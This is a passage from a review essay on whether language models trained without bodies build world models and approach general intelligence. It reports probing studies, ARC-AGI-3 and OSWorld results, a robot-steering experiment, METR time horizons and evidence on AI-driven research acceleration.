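Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that the model represents the board linearly after all. To detect this, the probe must be trained to classify discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, rather than by colour. So a probe may fail only because the researcher has described the world in different terms from those the model uses.

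Spiegel's objection to generalising from board games still applies, because an Othello transcript completely determines the board position, whereas ordinary writing leaves out most of what the writer could see.

### Colours, places and dates

Colour is a natural test of what models learn from text alone, since a text-only model has never seen any. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space in which distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

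Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) used prompts instead of probes. As Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the experiment, Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen displays. GPT-3 then performed well when asked for the codes of colours it had not been shown. In a similar test, a few examples linked direction words to positions in a small grid, and the largest models could then handle new grids and related words. Web pages list colour names with their codes, so GPT-3 may have memorised the answers to the colour test. This is much less of a worry for the grids, because they were made up for the experiment.

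Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map from Meta's Llama-2 models. They fed the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They also trained probes to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures, and ran similar tests on four smaller sets of places, artworks and headlines. They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The largest model scored 0.91 on world places and 0.84 on death years, but only 0.36 on places within New York City, many of them obscure.

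Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that these scores could mislead, because a model might record only which country a place is in, and the probe could learn where each country lies from its own training data. To test this, they left one country at a time out of that data. The probe's errors roughly doubled but stayed well below chance level, and it tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right position. They also fixed the value of a single neuron while a model completed sentences about when a song, film or book was written, and this changed the decade it predicted. They claim to have found ingredients of a world model, but say that a map and a timeline alone are not a model of causes.

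Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how much of this map needs a language model. He ran the same analysis on static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He also used vectors for Wikipedia articles, which have an advantage because each article is already matched to the right place or person. The table gives his results for the entries that have such a vector.

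| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error | R² for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static vectors for the words in the name (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static vector for the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Activations of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Activations of Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

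Llama-2 is clearly the most accurate on places, but most of its lead over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country. Simply guessing the middle of each place's country scores 0.96 or more. Even Llama-2 orders places poorly within countries. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the missing places.

The word vectors work because the words people use when writing about a place depend partly on where it is. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names further west have vectors closer to those of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains the same effect mathematically. How often two places or two dates appear together in text depends mostly on how far apart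 they are. The paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce maps and timelines in simple word-vector models, and it reports similar shapes in larger models.

Barenholtz's result counts against the claim that Llama-2 has learned a detailed map of the world, although his comparison can't test the neuron experiment. But his result doesn't support the argument that text contains too little information about the world. If a crude method that doesn't model sentences can recover the rough layout of the continents from text, the text must contain that layout.

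### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A model can also predict its data almost perfectly without learning what produces them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the coordinates of the planets and their sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems reached an R² above 0.9999.

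Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had learned this law should need few examples to predict forces. The researchers gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as further training, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When a comparison program received the masses, positions and velocities directly, it recovered Newton's law every time, so the test could be passed.

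Vafa and colleagues built a general test on the same idea. They give a trained model small sets of invented examples and see how it extends them to new cases. A model that has learned the state of its world, such as the position on a board, should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state and differently when they don't.

Training a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on transcripts of Othello games did not help it pass this test. Its score for treating identical boards alike was 0.70, about the same as an untrained network's, and its score for telling different boards apart fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained models tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. A model trained to reproduce the board itself often produced one with some discs wrong but the right set of legal moves.

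This suggests that a model may learn as much about its world as its training task rewards and then fail to apply that knowledge to a new task. It doesn't contradict the finding of Li and colleagues, whose interventions tested only whether the board representation affects the choice of legal moves.

It is less clear how far the orbit result extends to language models. The network had seen only coordinates, and Kepler also predicted orbits without a theory of gravity. A model trained on text doesn't have to discover Newton's law, because physicists have written it down. Floridi and colleagues describe this kind of borrowing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether prediction alone will uncover undiscovered laws than about whether a language model can use laws already in textbooks. There may also be a remedy, since Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a different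 type of network recovered the law of gravitation after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### The taxi model and its map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The best model chose a legal turn 99 per cent of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan. Forced detours also made its performance much worse. The researchers concluded that the model's picture of the city was incoherent.

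In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations and found that it contained a good map. From the activations, they could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also edited the activations to change the taxi's represented position to an intersection one move from its goal. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would reach the goal from there. It never did so without the edit, and substituting a random intersection worked only 8 per cent of the time. For about three-quarters of streets, they could also show that the model linked an intersection and a turn to the correct next intersection.

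The model made errors because its activations stopped encoding its position correctly. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. On journeys much longer than those in its training, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a different intersection can become stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

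They also found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, much as the Othello models grouped boards with the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues treat such grouping as a sign that a model lacks a world model. The taxi model, however, has both the grouping and an accurate map. The grouping makes many of its errors harmless, because when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it chooses is often legal at both.

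The 2024 verdict is better supported for the models trained on more direct routes. In the model trained only on shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify just 13 per cent of intersections. Their good result came from a model trained on random wandering, which covers a city far more thoroughly than efficient driving does. Text may leave gaps similar to those left by efficient driving, because people don't write at random and seldom write down what every reader already knows.

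### Ratings of concepts by people and models

If a body supplies knowledge that text lacks, models should differ from people most on questions about sensing and moving. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated on 18 scales. Some scales measure qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others measure how strongly people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the human raters.

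People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with a person less than two people agree with each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on non-sensory scales (four models on seven scales), they found no evidence that the model agreed less. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of the 20 on movement. All six involved GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. PaLM's ratings for movement had almost no relation to people's.

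Advocates of embodiment would predict this pattern, but Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may rarely describe which muscles they use, in which case more detailed text could help, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. The ratings can't show which explanation is right. They also measure how well a model estimates human experience, such as how strongly people associate the word "crane" with their torsos. That is different from knowing how objects behave, which is the knowledge an engineer needs to design a good crane.

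Rating scales may even overstate how closely models match people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two psychology experiments in which people list the properties that an abstract word brings to mind. It found a large and consistent gap between people and the 21 models it tested, though it also cites studies in which models approximated people's ratings for emotion, the senses and movement. The study found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models, so Gemma seems to have some of the relevant structure, even though it doesn't use it as people do.

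### What people born blind know about colour

People who have never seen colour are the closest human comparison to a model that has learned about colour only from text. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. If so, language can convey much of the structure of a sense that the learner lacks.

The comparison with blind people favours the models, though, because blind people still have their other senses, and Xu and colleagues note that knowledge from touch and internal sensations correlates with visual knowledge. Many of the studies also cover only a narrow set of words, such as colour terms.

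The cognitive scientist Trott writes in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* that if human understanding turned out to depend on the body, this would suggest that models trained on text cannot understand language, "at least in the same way that humans do". Such models might still reach many of the same answers in a different way.

### What images add

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not, so Xu and colleagues could compare each company's pair. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely linked to vision in people's ratings, and the strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26 per cent. The gains also extended beyond vision. On touch and on hand and arm actions, GPT-4's ratings matched individual people's ratings slightly more closely than those people's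 ratings matched one another.

OpenAI and Google changed much else between these models and have published few details, so training on images may not explain all of the improvement. But a larger or better-trained model would probably improve on all the scales, and it is hard to see why its gains would follow the visual scales so closely. There is also some evidence that models trained on images use what they learned from them when processing text. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* found that such models are sensitive to details, including colour, that a sentence implies without stating.

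The models made these gains without a body, which fits the view that they lacked a kind of data and is harder to explain if a learner has to move. However, images made little difference to the exam scores that Chalmers reports, so better knowledge of how things look and feel may matter little for written work.

### From internal structure to general ability

The experiments show that a network trained only on sequences of symbols can learn more than which symbols follow which. The Othello and taxi models both built and used representations of worlds they had never observed. But those worlds are tiny and have fixed rules, and Beckmann and colleagues leave open what a richer one would require. The evidence shows that models trained on ordinary text capture structure only partially, representing emotional tone well, geography roughly and bodily movement poorly.

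No one knows how complete such a structure has to be for general intelligence, so researchers can't tell from these results how far away it is. Internal structure is not a reliable guide even to performance on a single task. The orbit model predicted almost perfectly without learning the mechanics, while the taxi model had an accurate map and still made illegal turns. To find out whether a model can do a given job, researchers have to test it on that job.

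## Tests of models in virtual and physical environments

Researchers test models in settings that range from puzzle games on a coloured grid to a small robot on a real floor. If the lack of a body holds models back, they should do worse as the setting becomes more physical. Most of the models tested take in images as well as text but have never had a body, so the results concern the kind of system that companies now sell.

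### Games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games whose players must work out, without instructions, what the controls do and what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo and a click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Later levels combine rules learned in earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things fall and bounce.

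Players therefore have to learn by acting, which the passive kitten in Held and Hein's carousel could not do. But the games leave out almost everything else about having a body. Nothing changes until the player moves, so players aren't penalized for reacting slowly, and the designers wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning rather than perception.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the model needs:

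S = (h / a)²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the number taken by a roughly median player among the people who finished that level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure, and later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. Any level that a model finishes is therefore worth at least about 4 per cent, and a total near zero means that it finished few levels beyond the easy early ones.

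The foundation says humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two finished every level. The figure therefore means that some untrained people can finish each game, which is a weaker claim than that an average person can finish all of them.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

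Both of Astra's scores come from the same private set of games, but each used a different harness, the program that shows the model each new screen and passes its moves to the game. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense older material when the record grows long.

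Memory seems to explain most of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less than the 62.7 per cent run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news site The Decoder gives Sol's score in the official harness as 7.8 per cent. Some launch coverage, including TNW's own, compared that figure with Astra's 99.9 per cent, which overstates the improvement between the two models.

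ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. But the people who set the human baseline kept their memories between moves, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with them. A change in software removed the deficit, which matters more for the embodiment argument than which comparison is fairer.

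In the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed three more models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with scores between 97.7 and 100 per cent, though they may not all have used the same harness. Smaller models remain far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on the original ARC puzzles, which involve no interaction, but 2.55 per cent on the games.

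Practice on similar games could have inflated the top scores. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had seen much of the material from the two earlier ARC tests, partly because one Google model used the tests' colour code without being told it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few mechanics with the public ones, which makes practice less useful, but outsiders can't rule it out. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

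Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a system without a body cannot learn how an unfamiliar world works by acting in it. A sceptic can fairly reply that the designers removed real-time perception and movement, which Brooks considered difficult.

### Hours of work at a computer

A computer desktop is virtual, like a grid, but much messier. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) contains 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read a guide, use an old web portal, match emailed receipts to bank charges, and find an employee number in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim.

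The test produces two scores. The full-completion rate is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this rate in its chart. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed, and each task has about 27. An agent that completes most of the steps in every expense claim but submits none of the claims correctly could have a high partial score and a full-completion rate of zero.

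Human performance is known less precisely here than in the games. Two people completed each task while checking it, which shows that the tasks are possible but does not show how often ordinary office workers would succeed.

The scores have risen since June 2026, although differences between runs make it hard to say by how much. In late November, *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by project partner Snorkel AI, had two entries for Claude Opus 5 with the same listed settings but quite different results. According to the tracker Steel.dev, the June and August releases of the test differ in their tasks and grading, which may be the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a partial score on the tasks that work without internet access.

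| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | Run by Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Run by Yuan and colleagues, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% or 44.3% | 68.3% or 77.7% | Two entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Run by Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
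| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | Run by OpenAI, offline subset only |

By any of these figures, models still fail to finish more than half of the tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents usually clicked and typed competently, but lost track of instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. The agents spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on noticing and repairing mistakes. The main cause of failure was therefore not poor perception and clumsy control, which an advocate of embodiment could have claimed as support. In the June results, no model in the comparison by task length finished any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

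Tasks that depend on precise shapes and layouts, such as rebuilding a part in design software, are a more direct check. GPT-5.5's partial score on these was 51.2 per cent, slightly above its score on the whole set. Claude Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse, scoring 43.9 per cent on these tasks and about 49 per cent on the rest. Spatial work on a screen was therefore a relative weakness for only one of the two models. But the screen kept changing while the agent decided what to do in only six tasks, so the test includes little of the time pressure of acting in the physical world.

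Models are also known to lose track of instructions in purely verbal tests. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, separate embodied reasoning, which relies on physical interaction and immediate feedback, from reasoning that needs neither. One failure they describe in the second kind is weak working memory, in which earlier information interferes with the recall of newer updates much more than it does in people. An agent that carries on with its original plan after reading a new email seems to be making the same mistake.

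The researchers whom Song and colleagues cite disagree about the cause. Some blame the way a model spreads its attention across a long input, or its training to predict the next token. Others think that people develop memory and self-control by pursuing goals in a physical and social world, which models have never done. Models did better on ARC-AGI-3 with better record-keeping. This supports the first group, but only partly, because a model can store a message and still fail to act on it.

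### From a screen to a room

Unlike an expense portal, a room contains objects that can hide one another or break. In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) give the example of the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". To act on this request, a robot has to know where the cup is, whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it and what would happen if it fell.

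They call this knowledge a world model, and define it more strictly than many researchers who probe language models do. It has to represent hidden features of the surroundings, such as the position of a cup behind a box, and predict how those features change when the robot acts. A robot with such a model could simulate actions before moving. Engineers could also use the model to generate practice runs for training a controller, which would cost less than practicing with real objects.

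Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates scenes that a user can move through, and its SIMA 2 agent follows instructions inside 3D video games. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video to predict what happens next. Because these systems learn mainly from recordings or from play in virtual worlds, any success they have with real objects would support LeCun's argument for richer data more than the argument that AI needs a body.

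### A language model driving a robot

In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) had an existing model control a physical robot with two driven wheels and a forward-facing camera. At each step, the robot sent GPT-5.1 a picture, along with all the earlier pictures and the model's earlier reasoning. The model then chose one command, either to drive forward or backward for some number of seconds or to turn by some number of degrees. Separate electronics ran the motors, and the robot waited for the next command.

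In the first task the model had to find a toy penguin and touch it, and it succeeded in four trials out of five. In the failed trial the robot got stuck against a table leg, which it could not detect because it had no touch sensors. In the second task the model had to find the penguin and knock it over. It succeeded in two trials out of five, found the penguin but failed to topple it in one, and never found it in the other two. Spinelli and Martins did not measure how well people would do with the same camera and commands.

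The rates are very uncertain with so few trials. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 28 to 99 per cent for four successes out of five, and from about 5 to 85 per cent for two out of five. Song and colleagues distinguish outright failure from performance that looks adequate but collapses when a small detail of the task changes, and five trials with one toy can hardly detect the second problem.

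The individual runs are more informative than the totals. In one, the robot drove forward until the toy penguin was out of view. The model inferred that the penguin was now to the left and turned that way. In another, the robot drove into the penguin, backed away to see whether it had fallen, found it still standing and hit it again. The model had to keep track of an object it could no longer see and of how the robot's movement had changed the view.

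GPT-5.1 also made physical mistakes a person would be unlikely to make. A human driver would normally turn to face the toy penguin and then go straight. The model tended to advance while the penguin was still off to one side, turn a little and advance again, so it approached in a spiral. In the run where it had worked out that the penguin was to its left, it later saw a second penguin in the distance on the right and went after that one. Spinelli and Martins could not tell whether it had mistaken one toy for the other or had changed its target.

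They conclude that the results challenge the view that this kind of intelligence requires a body, since the model had trained on text and images and had never controlled a body. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5.1's training data to confirm this, and a model's written explanation of a move may not describe what produced it. The study does show that some knowledge acquired without a body can be used to guide one. But it involved no grasping, balance or quick reactions, so it provides no evidence about the skills that are hard for machines according to Moravec's paradox.

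### Does skill fall as the setting becomes more physical?

These results seem to show that cognitive skill is ahead of physical skill. The best models beat the human baseline in the grid games but finish fewer than half of the long desktop tasks, and an earlier model steered a small robot clumsily towards a toy. The results fit less well with the claim that general ability requires a body, because the games require a system to explore, work out the rules and plan, and a system without a body now does this more efficiently than a typical successful human player.

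However, the settings differ in more than their physical demands. People finish most of the games in a few minutes, while a typical desktop task takes an hour and a half and a single error spoils it. Desktop tasks are no more physical than grid games, so the drop in performance between them must have another cause, most likely the length of the tasks and the amount of information to track. Part of any further drop on a robot could have the same cause. The robot study also used GPT-5.1, a model from 2025, so its results should not be compared directly with Astra's. To isolate the effect of physical demands, researchers would have to test one current model on short and long tasks in each setting, and test people on the same tasks with the same controls.

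If the split is real, a machine's failure to drive or load a dishwasher is a poor predictor of when machines will be skilled at research or programming.

### Robot models that start from language

The newest robot systems include vision-language-action models, networks that turn images and instructions into movements. According to Pezzulo and colleagues, several of these start from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, because no comparable amount of data exists for sight or movement. Engineers then train the network on other kinds of data, and sometimes let the robot practise for a much shorter time at the end.

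Pezzulo and colleagues stress that people develop in the opposite order, learning as children how objects and other people behave before attaching words to that knowledge. They also argue that abstract thought reuses older brain circuits for movement. Certain cells near the hippocampus track an animal's position as it explores. In rats, cells of the same kind track the pitch of a sound, and brain scans of people show similar activity when they compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. If thought depends on such circuits, a system that begins with words may lack what makes human reasoning flexible.

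This is better evidence than Brooks's comparison of evolutionary timescales, because it identifies a mechanism. But it only describes how brains do the job, and the same circuits could have arisen because evolution had nothing else to build on. According to the same paper, much of this navigation system exists before the animal has explored anything, and movement then adjusts it to the world. This complicates the emphasis on experience, because it means animals begin with structure they didn't learn. Training on text could give a robot a different kind of head start, although nobody has shown that text can replace circuits that evolved to control a body.

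These robots support only a weaker version of the embodiment argument. If a system had to acquire physical skill before language could be of any use to it, as the stronger version holds, engineers would gain little by starting from a language model. But they still have to add images and recorded movements, which supports the weaker claim that text leaves out much of what a body needs. Pezzulo and colleagues list learning continually, adapting to new tasks and working reliably with people as unsolved problems.

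How soon engineers can give a language model the physical skill it lacks depends largely on how quickly they can collect data on movement. Robots and people have to produce this data in real time, whereas the text used to train language models already existed.

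## Measured trends in capability and forecasts drawn from them

Progress on computer-based work does not depend on data about physical movement, and tests of AI models on such work now go back far enough to show a trend. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, produces the best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

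### How METR computes a time horizon

Most tests are little use for tracking progress over many years, because models soon reach the top score and researchers move to a harder test with a different scale. METR wanted to put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write whole programs. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR did this by combining several sets of tasks and ranking every task by how long a human expert takes to finish it.

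METR first times skilled people on each task. The original 170 tasks came from programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). They ranged from spotting a suspicious file in a few seconds to an eight-hour job of speeding up code for graphics chips. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls as the tasks get longer:

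p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80 per cent.

A model's 50 and 80 per cent horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes. Putting both figures into the equation gives k ≈ 0.58, a gentle slope. On that curve, the model would complete about 22 per cent of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but fail about 3 or 4 per cent of one-minute tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon can therefore still be unreliable on tasks much shorter than five hours.

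Understanding AI reports that the 50 per cent horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The last of these figures has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR called the measurement extremely noisy. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) had just enlarged the set to 228 tasks, but few of them are long enough to challenge the best models. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, a few lucky or unlucky runs can determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent. In May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. So the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down later in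 2026.

### One extrapolation at two speeds

METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by roughly 10 a year instead of 3.3. The estimate depends on which models are included, and METR's January 2026 table gave doubling times of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023.

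Results from early 2026 fit the faster trend better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, notes that the old trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February.

METR originally projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Reaching it from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours takes log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8 doublings, which is about 27 months at seven months per doubling and about 13 months at 3.5. The table starts from the beginning of February 2026 and also includes the two ends of METR's confidence interval.

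| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (low end) | January 2029 | July 2027 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | April 2028 | March 2027 |
| 66 hours (high end) | November 2026 | June 2026 |

Halving the doubling time brings the central date forward by 13 months. Uncertainty about the starting point moves it even more, by 26 months at the slower rate. Requiring 80 per cent success would make every date later. If the gap between the two horizons stayed as wide as it was for Opus 4.5, the delay would be about two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster rate.

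A model with a one-month horizon would still not have general intelligence, because METR's tasks are cleaner and better structured than most real work, which involves ambiguity and dealing with other people. Second Thoughts argued in 2025 that people had misread the original study as a forecast of AGI within five years, when it had little bearing on AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The point about AGI still holds, but the claim about aggressive forecasts has held up poorly because the trend has since steepened.

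### Mathematics and a combined index

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the best Tier 4 score had risen from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch had since corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Corrections on that scale can explain some of the rise but not most of it.

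The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so researchers can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked which best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

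That acceleration began in 2024, and a second one is much harder to see in the public figures. Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year it estimates for the trend since September 2024.

None of these measures includes a physical task, so they can't show how close models are to AGI under definitions that include manual work. The results are evidence against the claim that models without bodies are stuck far below expert level at intellectual work. The strength of that evidence depends on whether skill at problems with checkable answers carries over to work that has no checkable answer.

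### Can models do research?

Scientific research is a good test of this, because a researcher has to choose the question and judge whether an answer is interesting. It also matters for timelines, since AI that could do AI research would speed up its own development.

Some good evidence supports the sceptic. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, but this is the pattern we would expect if models are better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) interprets the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat, although scores on other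 tests rose.

Companies' own figures support the opposite conclusion, though they are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the eightfold figure would imply under standard economic assumptions. If each line of code is as good as before, a researcher's total effective output more than doubles in every model he tried. Others at METR disagree with him, and the result depends mostly on the assumption about code quality.

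Anthropic had also reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding reading of that claim, in which AI helps as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. It considers that reading very unlikely to be true.

METR was also cautious at first. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence, which included a staff survey, too weak to support it. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key area of research. Six months later, it published a very different assessment.

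### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

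The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The calculation includes several models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that with public models alone one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

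Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already questioned that jump, suggesting that Mythos might simply be an unusually large model, in which case progress would slow again once computing power returned to its trend. METR, which saw the figures for training computation, is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration. The newer internal models also make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump.

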